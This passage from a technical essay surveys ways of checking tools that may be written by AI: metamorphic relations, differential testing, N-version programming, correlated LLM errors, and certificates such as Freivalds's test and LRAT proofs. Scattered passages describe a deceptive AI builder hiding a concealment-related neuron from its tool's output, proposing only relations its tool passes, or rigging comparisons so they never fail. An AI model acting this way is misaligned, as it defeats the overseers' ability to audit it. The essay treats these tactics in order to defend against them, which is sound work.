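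Metamorphic relations can also test a solver's completeness. Janus, a tool Winterer describes, changes a formula while preserving its satisfiability and checks whether the solver unexpectedly returns "unknown". It found 31 such bugs. *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026) extends the approach to performance.

### Programs that agree on the inputs that matter

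For compilers, which translate source code into machine code, the obvious relation is that two programs with the same behaviour should still behave identically after compilation. It is hard to produce varied pairs of programs that provably agree on every input. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, require agreement only on a chosen set of inputs I:

P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I

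Making such a pair is easy. The researchers run a program P on the inputs in I and record which lines never execute. They delete some of those lines to get Q, compile both programs, and run both on I. If the outputs differ, the compiler has made a mistake. (The programs must be deterministic, or their outputs could differ for other reasons.)

The deleted lines don't affect these runs, but they do affect the compiler, which has to produce code that works for every input. In one case, the researchers started with a test program that every compiler they tried had handled correctly, and deleted some error branches that never ran. This made a function short enough for the compiler Clang to copy it into the place that called it, and two of Clang's optimisations then combined to produce wrong code.

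Le and colleagues reported 147 confirmed bugs in the compilers GCC and LLVM after eleven months. According to the slides *emi testing*, 95 of these produced wrong code, 33 crashed the compiler and 19 affected performance. Later versions of the method changed the programs in other ways. *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* (Le and Sun, 2015) reported 72 more bugs in 19 months. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (Sun, 2016) also changed code that runs, and reported 168 in 13 months.

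Le and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler for part of the C language with formally verified components. They found a few faults in its front end but none in the verified components. This is good evidence for verification, though they tested CompCert less than the other compilers, and it performs fewer optimisations.

They also suggest that the method could test program analysers. Suppose a program divides by zero when its input is 7. Deleting code that doesn't run on 7 can't prevent the division, so a sound analyser must not certify any of the shortened programs as free of division by zero. The examiner could make thousands of these programs from one known failure.

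Similar relations are easy to write for other verification tools, again as illustrations:

- A proof checker that accepts a proof should still accept it after someone consistently renames the variables or adds an assumption that the proof never uses.
- A neural-network verifier might certify that no change of up to 0.1 in any pixel alters a classifier's answer. It must then never report a counterexample with changes of up to 0.05, because the smaller range lies inside the larger one.

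### Networks with the same function

Interpretability tools take a network as input, so the examiner can make a follow-up input by changing the network's weights without changing what it computes. The table lists four such changes. The expected results are for a tool that is supposed to measure how much each neuron, or each part of the network's input, contributes to the network's answer.

| Change | Expected result | Status |
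|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections | The same neurons under their new numbers | Illustration |
| Add a dead neuron, whose outgoing weights are all zero | The same list, without the new neuron | Illustration |
| Multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number | The same contributions | Illustration of a published principle |
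| Add a constant to every input and correct the first layer's biases for it | The same contributions | Published test |

The examiner can give a dead neuron the same incoming weights as the most active neuron in the layer. The dead neuron will then be just as active, but nothing later in the network receives its signal, so a tool that reports it is measuring activity instead of influence.

Rescaling exposes the same confusion more subtly. A ReLU neuron passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing the next weight by c cancels the change. For example, these two networks are identical for every x:

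ReLU(2x) × 3 = ReLU(20x) × 0.3

At x = 1, the neuron's activation is 2 in the network on the left and 20 in the network on the right. The gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the activation changes, is 3 on the left and 0.3 on the right. Activation times gradient is 6 in both networks (2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3), so a tool that uses this product satisfies the relation.

A tool that ranks neurons by activation gives a different ranking after the rescaling. Suppose the layer has a second neuron with an activation of 5 and an outgoing weight of 1, so it contributes 5 to the output. This neuron ranks above the first by activation before the rescaling (5 against 2), but below it afterwards (5 against 20). If the tool uses activation times gradient instead, the second neuron ranks below the first both times (5 against 6). The rescaling doesn't change the network's behaviour, so the ranking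 by activation can't be a ranking by importance.

But if a tool is only supposed to report how active each neuron is, it should return 2 and then 20.

Computers round numbers, so the examiner should allow small differences or scale by a power of two, which normally causes no rounding. The examiner also has to keep any random choices the tool makes the same across runs. Scaling may not work on the many current language models that don't use ReLU, but reordering neurons and adding dead ones still work. If the tool relies on an SAE trained on the original activations, the examiner must retrain it or transform it to match the new network.

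*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, 2017) sets out the principle of implementation invariance, which says that if two networks give the same output for every input, an attribution method should assign each part of the input the same importance in both networks. This is a reasonable requirement for a tool that explains which inputs matter, but not for a circuit finder. One network might sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours and another by splitting and merging, and a good circuit finder should report the difference. Rescaling and reordering are safer because they keep the mechanism and change only how the weights implement it.

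Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues developed the input-shift test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. In a one-input version, the original network computes 3x and the changed network computes 3x′ − 30, where x′ = x + 10. For x = 2, both give 6. The gradient is 3 in both, so a saliency map made of gradients doesn't change. But some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the original network and 3 × 12 = 36 for the changed network.

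Passing this test is not enough, so an examiner also needs relations that require the output to change. Guided BackProp passes because it uses only the network's weights and which neurons are active, and the shift affects neither. But it failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights, which also compares two related runs and requires their outputs to differ.

### Faults that a relation cannot detect

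Metamorphic testing compares a tool's outputs with each other, so a tool that is consistently wrong can pass. A tool that always returns an empty list or a blank saliency map satisfies every relation in the table. A solver that always answers "satisfiable" passes the half of the semantic fusion tests that fuse satisfiable formulas, and one that always answers "unknown" never gives a wrong answer in either half. The examiner therefore also needs some cases with known answers, such as planted faults or constructed networks, to show that the tool finds anything.

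A less obvious example is in *Retromorphic Testing* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The researchers test a program for the discrete Fourier transform, which converts a sequence of numbers into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. Each output is a sum in which the input numbers have different multipliers:

X_k = Σ x_n · exp(−2πi·kn/N)

Adding a constant c to the first number, x₀, should raise every output by c. The faulty program, which has 1 in place of the 2 in the exponent, still satisfies this relation, because n is 0 for the first number and the exponential is therefore exp(0) = 1 with either constant. No matter how many random inputs are tested, this relation would not reveal the fault.

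Yu and Guo instead run a second program that reverses the first and check whether it returns the original input. For the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, the round trip returned 0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32, which exposed the fault. Testing a circuit finder on networks from Tracr is similar, since the compiler turns a program into a network and the tool has to recover the program. The second program must also be trusted, and using the same program in both directions is risky. Yu and Guo suggest testing a program for 1/x by applying it twice, which should return x, but a program that returns its input unchanged would also pass.

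*Intramorphic Testing* (Rigger and Su, 2022) keeps the input the same and changes the program. For example, reversing the comparison in a sorting program should reverse its output. The paper's faulty sorter turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 1, and the version with the reversed comparison gives 3, 2, 3. Neither output is the reverse of the other, so the test exposes the mistake even though both versions contain it. But the examiner has to understand the tool's code well enough to predict what a change should do, and examiners of AI-written code often can't.

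### Judging a set of relations

*Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2026) uses a small example to show why some relations are more useful than others. A program should return the absolute difference between x and y, but it mistakenly adds 1 whenever x is not larger than y. Swapping the inputs should not change the answer, but the program returns 2 for (2, 3) and 1 for (3, 2), so this relation exposes the fault. Adding the same number to both inputs should not change the answer either, but this relation cannot expose the fault, whatever numbers are chosen. For example, the program returns 2 for both (2, 3) and (3, 4).

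The swap works because it makes the program run different code. Metamorphic coverage measures this. If Cov(t) is the set of lines that run on input t, then

MC(t₁, t₂) = (Cov(t₁) ∪ Cov(t₂)) − (Cov(t₁) ∩ Cov(t₂))

This is the set of lines that run on one input but not the other. For the swap, it contains the two lines that compute the answer, and for the added constant, it is empty. Ordinary line coverage can't distinguish the two relations, because both run every line given enough inputs.

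Ba and colleagues checked the measure against 64 bugs that metamorphic testing had found in databases, compilers and solvers. In 50 cases, the code that developers later changed to fix the bug overlapped with the lines in MC. When they used the measure to guide the choice of test inputs for databases, they found 41% more bugs than with ordinary coverage. These results are encouraging, but the 64 bugs provide little evidence about the bugs that metamorphic testing misses, because it had caught all of them.

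MC probably won't help much with interpretability tools. A feature lister does the same matrix multiplications for every network of a given shape, so it would run almost exactly the same lines of code after the neurons were reordered or rescaled, and MC would be close to zero even for a good relation. Ba and colleagues concede that a relation can find faults when MC is zero, although they found no such case in their evaluation.

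The mutation score suits these tools better. Here a faulty copy of the tool counts as caught if it violates at least one relation. As an illustration, take a tool that lists the neurons in layer 12 that contribute most to an answer, and make five faulty copies:

- One ranks neurons by activation alone. It violates the rescaling relation.
- One reads layer 11. It violates the reordering relation, because its list doesn't change when the examiner renumbers the neurons in layer 12.
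- One always prints the same neuron numbers, so it also violates the reordering relation.
- One lists the neurons that contribute least. It violates the dead-neuron relation, because the new neuron contributes nothing and goes straight onto its list.
- One works correctly but always leaves out a neuron that is active when the model conceals something. If it recognises this neuron by its role in the network and not by its number, it satisfies every relation.

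The mutation score is 4/5, and the surviving copy is the one that a deceptive builder would write.

Mutation scores take a lot of computing. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, measuring them took 359 times as long as measuring metamorphic coverage. The scores can also be misleadingly high or low. One set of relations for a deep-learning compiler raised so many false alarms that it seemed to catch every faulty copy. Semantic fusion caught only about 0.01% of the faulty solvers. Ba and colleagues explain that most of the random changes left the solver unable to give consistent answers for the original formulas, so the test couldn't go ahead. An examiner should therefore run the relations on a trusted tool before counting how many faulty copies they catch, and also check how many of those copies the relations can test.

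### Relations proposed by a language model

Finding good relations takes knowledge of the subject, which is why someone might ask a language model for them. Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 12 used metamorphic relations in their test oracles. In one of these, the model inferred the relations without any existing specification, and the relations then served as the specification. Mughal and Bilal did not calculate an overall success rate because the studies' benchmarks and measures differed too much.

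The risks that the 83 studies report most often are weak oracles and hallucination. A hallucinated relation is a rule that isn't true, such as equal distances in both directions on a map with one-way streets. It wastes the examiner's time on false alarms, but somebody is likely to notice the mistake. A weak relation is harder to spot because it is true. For example, running a program twice on the same input should give the same result, but almost any program without random choices will pass that test, even if its results are wrong. Mughal and Bilal also found that researchers usually judge a generated oracle by its resemblance to a known one, and less often by whether it catches injected faults. A weak relation could score well on resemblance.

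The danger is greater when the model that proposes the relations also built the tool. A builder that misunderstood the request may propose relations based on the same misunderstanding. For example, if it thinks "important" means "highly active", it will not suggest rescaling a neuron. A deceptive builder can offer a long list of true relations that its tool satisfies and leave out the one that would expose it.

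An examiner can still use relations the builder suggests, because each can be checked regardless of who suggested it. The arguments for combining satisfiable formulas and for rescaling a ReLU neuron each take a few lines. The examiner should ask for such an argument with every relation and check it, then test how well the whole set detects faulty copies of the tool that the builder has not seen. The builder should not supply the code that transforms the inputs and compares the outputs, because a comparison that always reports "no violation" would make every relation pass.

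## Independent reimplementation and agreement between tools

Metamorphic tests can miss a tool that is consistently wrong, so the examiner may also want to compare it with another tool. Two programs that follow the same specification, such as two programs for sorting a list, should give the same output, and if they don't, at least one of them is wrong. But two programs that use different methods to answer a loosely worded question, such as which words mattered to a model, can give different answers without either having a bug.

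### Differential testing

In differential testing, the examiner runs several programs that are meant to do the same job on the same input and looks into any differences. Nobody needs to know the correct output in advance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used this method with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in the C language:

1. Csmith writes a program that ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables.
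2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. A script runs the translations and compares their checksums.
4. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake. With three or more compilers, the one in the minority is the main suspect.

The first step is the hardest. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which make a program meaningless, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the standard allows more than one behaviour. If a test program contains any of these, two correct compilers can produce different results. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

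In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspect this is because most of the bugs are in stages that work on a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs a lot between compilers. Agreement between unrelated compilers is therefore strong evidence that the output is correct, at least for the kind of program Csmith generates. The researchers concede that they would not notice a mistake that all the compilers made.

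If there is only one compiler, testers can compare its optimisation levels or its versions. *Compiler Testing* (Tang, Ren and colleagues, 2018) describes both strategies and notes that differential testing is weak for new programming languages. AI-written interpretability tools have the same problem, because often no other program does the same job, and the examiner then has to get someone to write one.

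For the feature lister, the examiner might specify a particular SAE, the activations after layer 12, and a list of the ten most active latents. If a second programmer follows this description but the builder's tool reads layer 11, the two lists will probably differ on the first text. A null test would miss this mistake. But "layer 12" is ambiguous, because some software numbers layers from zero and some from one. If both programmers misread it in the same way, their lists will match and both will be wrong.

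### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable through independent rewrites. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The case for this method is strongest if the versions fail independently. Two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would then both fail on one in a million.

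*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program from an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, where it had already run on several million test cases. Any difference in the 241 outputs counted as a failure.

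The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. To test for independence, the researchers used each version's failure rate pᵢ to calculate how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by chance:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

P₀, the probability that no version fails, is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). P₁ is the probability that exactly one version fails. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, gives the expected number of joint failures as 127 in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about a hundred standard deviations higher. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

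About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer after rounding. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification before their experiment, after the institute's experiment exposed ambiguities in an earlier version, and they did not blame it for the shared faults. All the common faults found in a preliminary analysis occurred at both universities, so using two universities did not prevent them.

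### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to introduce N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually on a small problem with too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study at UCLA, the critics removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these was identical.

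Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is a mistake, because a vote fails when several versions are wrong on the same input. In their experiment, faults that looked unrelated often caused this. They found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which gave the programmers less freedom to write different programs.

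Their reply gives only one side of the dispute, but it cites a later result that is hard for the critics to explain. A NASA-led group tested 20 programs from four universities, written with a method similar to UCLA's, and also found that the failures were not independent.

Voting still helped the 1986 programs, as groups of three had an average failure rate of 0.00004, roughly 17 times lower than single programs. If the versions had failed independently at the average rate, the groups' failure rate would have been about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, more than 400 times lower than single programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations based on independence could greatly overstate the benefit of N-version programming, not that it was useless.

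Software that people's lives depend on may need a failure rate too low to measure in any practical test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates either.

### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

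P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and E[θ]² is the rate at which two programs would fail together if they failed independently. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real program.

Suppose half of all programmers get a special case wrong, the case makes up 1% of inputs, and everyone gets the rest right. The average failure rate is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs. The actual rate is 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025, which is a hundred times higher.

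In this example, if the builder's tool is wrong on an input, a single rewrite is also wrong half the time (0.0025/0.005). With five rewrites, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Comparing several rewrites therefore exposes most of these errors. A majority vote doesn't help, however, because on the special case the majority of any odd number of versions is wrong half the time. If 60% of programmers got the case wrong, adding more versions would make the vote worse. An examiner who finds a disagreement should settle it by checking the specification instead of counting votes.

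Eckhardt and Lee count two versions as failing together even if their wrong outputs differ. This is the right measure for voting, but it is too pessimistic for differential testing, where two different wrong outputs still reveal a problem. Differential testing will often catch a joint failure when the tools output lists of ten latents, but never when they answer yes or no, because two wrong yes-or-no answers always match.

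### Language models make the same mistakes

An examiner can now ask several AI systems to rewrite a tool, which is cheaper than hiring several programmers, but different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong. On one data set, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the two have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

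*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds the same pattern in multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If there were four options, random errors would coincide only a third of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

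*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts whose errors are equally large and have pairwise correlation r leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of the error variance. That is about 85% for r = 0.77 and 33% for independent errors, so the second and third models add little.

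These studies mostly tested knowledge and judgement, but *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) notes that models also often converge on the same incorrect solution on coding tasks.

The most direct evidence comes from a study that repeated the 1986 experiment with AI models in place of human programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding systems and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests.

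| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independence | 127 | 115 |

The AI versions failed less often than the students' programs, but they also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The ratio of actual to expected joint failures is lower than in 1986, but this is a poor measure of progress because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, which raised the expected number and lowered the ratio. The 13 Pascal versions had 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

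Most of the versions that failed had the same geometric fault. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. When the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is enormous, even though a circle about as wide as the distance between the two outer points would contain them.

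Ron and colleagues also simulated a vote for every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. However, more than half of the original average came from the one very bad program, which the other two versions in a group can usually outvote. The groups that did fail were wrong on about 416 inputs on average, so voting did almost nothing to correct the shared fault.

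Comparing all 48 versions would have exposed it. Of these, 27 never failed, so a majority vote would have been right on every input. But this is a single problem, and its specification is decades old, so some of the models may have seen solutions during training.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems in five languages. The gains from voting were less than half of what they would have been if the models failed independently, and no group of models did better than the best single one. This is consistent with the results of Ron and colleagues, whose best versions never failed, so no vote could have beaten them. Voting helps when the examiner can't tell which version is best, as is usually the case without a test oracle.

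### Making a rewrite more independent

The best-supported advice is to use a different model family. In the study of 224 problems, the choice of model had the largest effect on whether versions failed together, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking the builder for five versions in different styles is a poor substitute for asking five models. Models from different companies can still make the same errors, as the Google and Writer models show. The examiner can give several models problems with known answers, measure how often each pair makes the same mistake, and choose a model whose errors overlap little with the builder's.

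A different programming language helps less. It had a moderate effect in that study, and Ron and colleagues found many pairs of programs in different languages that failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language does prevent the two programs from sharing a faulty library, unless the new library is just a wrapper around the old one. A different algorithm may help more, if Yang and colleagues are right about why compilers rarely share bugs. For example, if the builder's tool calculates gradients with a standard library, the rewrite could estimate them by changing each activation slightly and measuring the effect on the output.

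Someone other than the builder should also interpret the original request. If the builder turns "find the important neurons" into a specification that ranks neurons by activation, every correct reimplementation of that specification will repeat the misunderstanding. The examiner can have two people write specifications separately and compare them before anyone writes code. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that did this with two specifications in a formal language. In another project, one person wrote specifications in three languages, which Knight and Leveson say provided only "syntactic" independence. The person or model writing the second tool should not see the builder's code, because they may copy its mistakes.

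The tests also need a different author. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Random inputs help, but they may rarely include the difficult cases.

Independently reimplementing smaller parts of the trusted base, such as the kernels that check Lean proofs, is also useful. Comparing compilers can help expose deliberate tampering, though a builder that wants to deceive the examiner creates further problems.

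### When different methods disagree

All of this assumes a specification that allows only one correct answer. Interpretability methods often lack such a specification because researchers define "important" or "feature" in different ways.

Suppose a model labels a text as a contract if it contains "shall" or "must", and one text contains both. One attribution tool removes each word separately, leaving the other in place. The label doesn't change either time, so both words score 0. A second tool starts with neither word and adds them one at a time. Whichever word it adds first changes the label and scores 1, and the other scores 0. The tool averages over both orders, so each word scores 1/2. Both tools work correctly. The first measures whether removing a word changes the label when the other is present, and the second divides the credit between them.

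In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four data sets and found that the methods often disagreed. One of their measures of agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. If one method's top three words are "rent, deposit, tenant" and another's are "deposit, rent, notice", this share is 2/3, although no word has the same rank in both lists. They also found that practitioners often used ad hoc rules to decide which method to believe.

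SAEs trained with the same code, data and settings can still learn different features if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the random numbers that training starts from. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that only about 30% of features recurred across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B. They concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to break activations down, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

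The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE and on how the examiner measures it. Xiangchen Song and colleagues (2025) used a version of the MCC and reported an average similarity of about 0.80 between dictionaries from different runs. An average can hide many poor matches. If three pairs of latents have a cosine of 0.95 and seven have 0.65, the average is 0.74, but only three pairs match if a match requires a cosine above 0.7.

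If the builder's SAE has a latent for "sums of money" and a second run doesn't, the difference isn't evidence of a bug. An SAE with too few latents may learn different features in each run, or one run may split a feature that another keeps whole. But the difference counts against a report that presents one run's dictionary as the model's own list of features. The examiner can ask the builder for several runs and the share of them in which each reported latent appears.

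Two tools can also find conflicting circuits when both work correctly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough to search the possible explanations exhaustively. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

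To see how this can happen, take a network that should answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. It has four internal units:

- P is 1 if at least one input is on.
- Q is 1 if both are on.
- R is 1 if only A is on.
- S is 1 if only B is on.

The network answers "yes" if P − Q + R + S is greater than 0.5. The sum is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. If a circuit finder keeps only P and Q, or only R and S, the sum is 1 or 0 and every answer is still right. One tool could therefore keep P and Q and report that the network checks for "at least one but not both", while another could keep R and S and report that it checks for "only A or only B". The two circuits are equally small and accurate but have no units in common. Both are sufficient, so it would be wrong to report either as the only one.

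An examiner looking for bugs should therefore start by reimplementing the builder's exact method. The specification has to fix everything that could change the answer, including the replacement values, the example texts and the random seed. For the contract example, it would set whether words are removed one at a time or results are averaged over orders. If the two programs disagree by more than rounding can explain, at least one has a bug or the specification is ambiguous. Once they agree, the examiner can use a different method to test whether the conclusion depends on how the builder defined the question. If the examiner tries the different method first, they can't easily tell whether a disagreement comes from a bug or from the definitions.

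Agreement between methods can be misleading too. Guided GradCAM includes Guided BackProp's calculation, so the two can produce similar maps without confirming each other. Both outline the objects in a picture, and both kept producing the same outlines after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the classifier. SAEs trained with different seeds may likewise agree because they all represent features as directions, so every run might split a circular feature into similar pieces.

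The examiner can test whether agreement between two methods is good evidence by running both on networks constructed so that the correct components are known. If both methods often report the same wrong component in these networks, their agreement on a language model is only weak evidence that they are right.

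## Certificates for individual results

An examiner can check every answer a tool gives instead of trying to establish that the tool is reliable in general. Some answers are easy to check directly, like the solver's answer of 4. For others, the tool can supply a certificate, a record that lets a simpler program confirm the answer. The examiner then has to trust only that program. This method also guards against a tool that behaves well only during tests, because the examiner checks the answers they actually use.

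### Program checking

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, quote Blum's definition of a program checker. The checker receives a program P, an input I and a number k that sets the level of confidence. It may also run P on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

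- If P is correct on every input, the checker reports "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- If P gives a wrong answer on I, the checker reports "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

If P is right on I but wrong elsewhere, either report is acceptable.

A checker could meet both conditions by running a correct program and comparing the answers, but an examiner who had a correct program wouldn't need P. Kompella and Adleman therefore look for checkers that run much faster than any program for the problem, not counting P's running time. They note that a checker tests the whole computation, including the hardware and operating system, and that it works for any program meant to solve the same problem. So an examiner could write the checker before the builder starts work. Checking each answer does take extra computation.

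Their own checker is for modular exponentiation, which means finding the remainder of a^b after division by m. It uses the rule a^b × a^f = a^(b+f). Suppose a program returns 5 as the remainder of 3⁴ after division by 7, when the right answer is 4. The checker picks a random f, say 2, and has the program compute the remainders of 3² and 3⁶. The program correctly returns 2 and 1. By the rule, 5 × 2 should also leave remainder 1, but it leaves 3, so the checker reports a bug. This works only if the program gives correct results for most other exponents, so the checker tests that first, beginning with simple squaring.

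The definition treats P as a fixed program whose answer to one question doesn't depend on earlier ones. A deceptive tool that remembered earlier questions could adjust its answers to fit them, so the examiner should restart it from the same state before each question.

### Freivalds's test of a matrix product

Much of what an interpretability tool computes is matrix multiplication, which has an especially simple checker. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) dates it to 1977, when Rūsiņš Freivalds published it. Suppose a tool claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The examiner picks a vector r of random zeros and ones and compares

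A(Br) with Cr

If C is right, the two are always equal. Take this example, in which the tool gets the last entry wrong:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The tool returns C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last entry should be 50.

For r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), which exposes the mistake. For r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the check misses the mistake. Two of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose it.

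A wrong product passes one trial with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is d × rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Once the rest of r is fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this entry by d, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

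Each trial takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, as *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) notes. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, that is about 300 million multiplications of single numbers per trial, or 6 billion for 20 trials, compared with a trillion to compute the product the standard way. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* pairs the test with Strassen's method, which is faster than the standard method but needs more complicated code that is prone to bugs. The same checker works for both methods.

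The examiner must choose r after the tool has committed to C. A tool with access to r = (1, 0) beforehand could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. The examiner has to allow a small difference between the two sides because of rounding, so the test can miss errors below that size. The test saves no work when B is a single vector, as *Maverick* (2026) points out, because the check takes as much work as the calculation.

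A pass shows only that the arithmetic is right. If the feature lister uses activations from layer 11 when it should have used layer 12, but multiplies them correctly, the product will still pass. The examiner therefore has to supply A and B, or at least confirm where they came from.

### Proofs that a formula has no solution

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a formula, where a clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Many verification tools translate problems into such formulas. For example, a program analyser might use one to determine whether a program can divide by zero within its first hundred steps. The examiner can check a solution by substituting its values into the formula, but needs a certificate to check a report that no solution exists.

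The certificate is a list of new clauses, each of which a checker can justify from the earlier ones. It ends with the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can't hold. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a small example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps, numbered 5 and 6. Step 5 adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. The check assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which contradicts clause 2, so x must be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then makes y true, which contradicts clause 4.

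This certificate is in the style of LRAT, a format in which each step cites the clauses that justify it. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the citations, so the checker has to search for the clauses. An LRAT checker doesn't need to search, so it is small enough for people to prove it correct. Both formats also allow steps that don't follow from the earlier clauses but can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, such as introducing a new variable as an abbreviation.

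Certificates can be very large. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver in 2016 to settle a question about colouring whole numbers, and the DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2018) settled another colouring problem with a two-petabyte proof, which a formally verified checker confirmed. Checking has become faster relative to solving, and according to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking LRAT proofs from the solver CaDiCaL can now take less time than solving.

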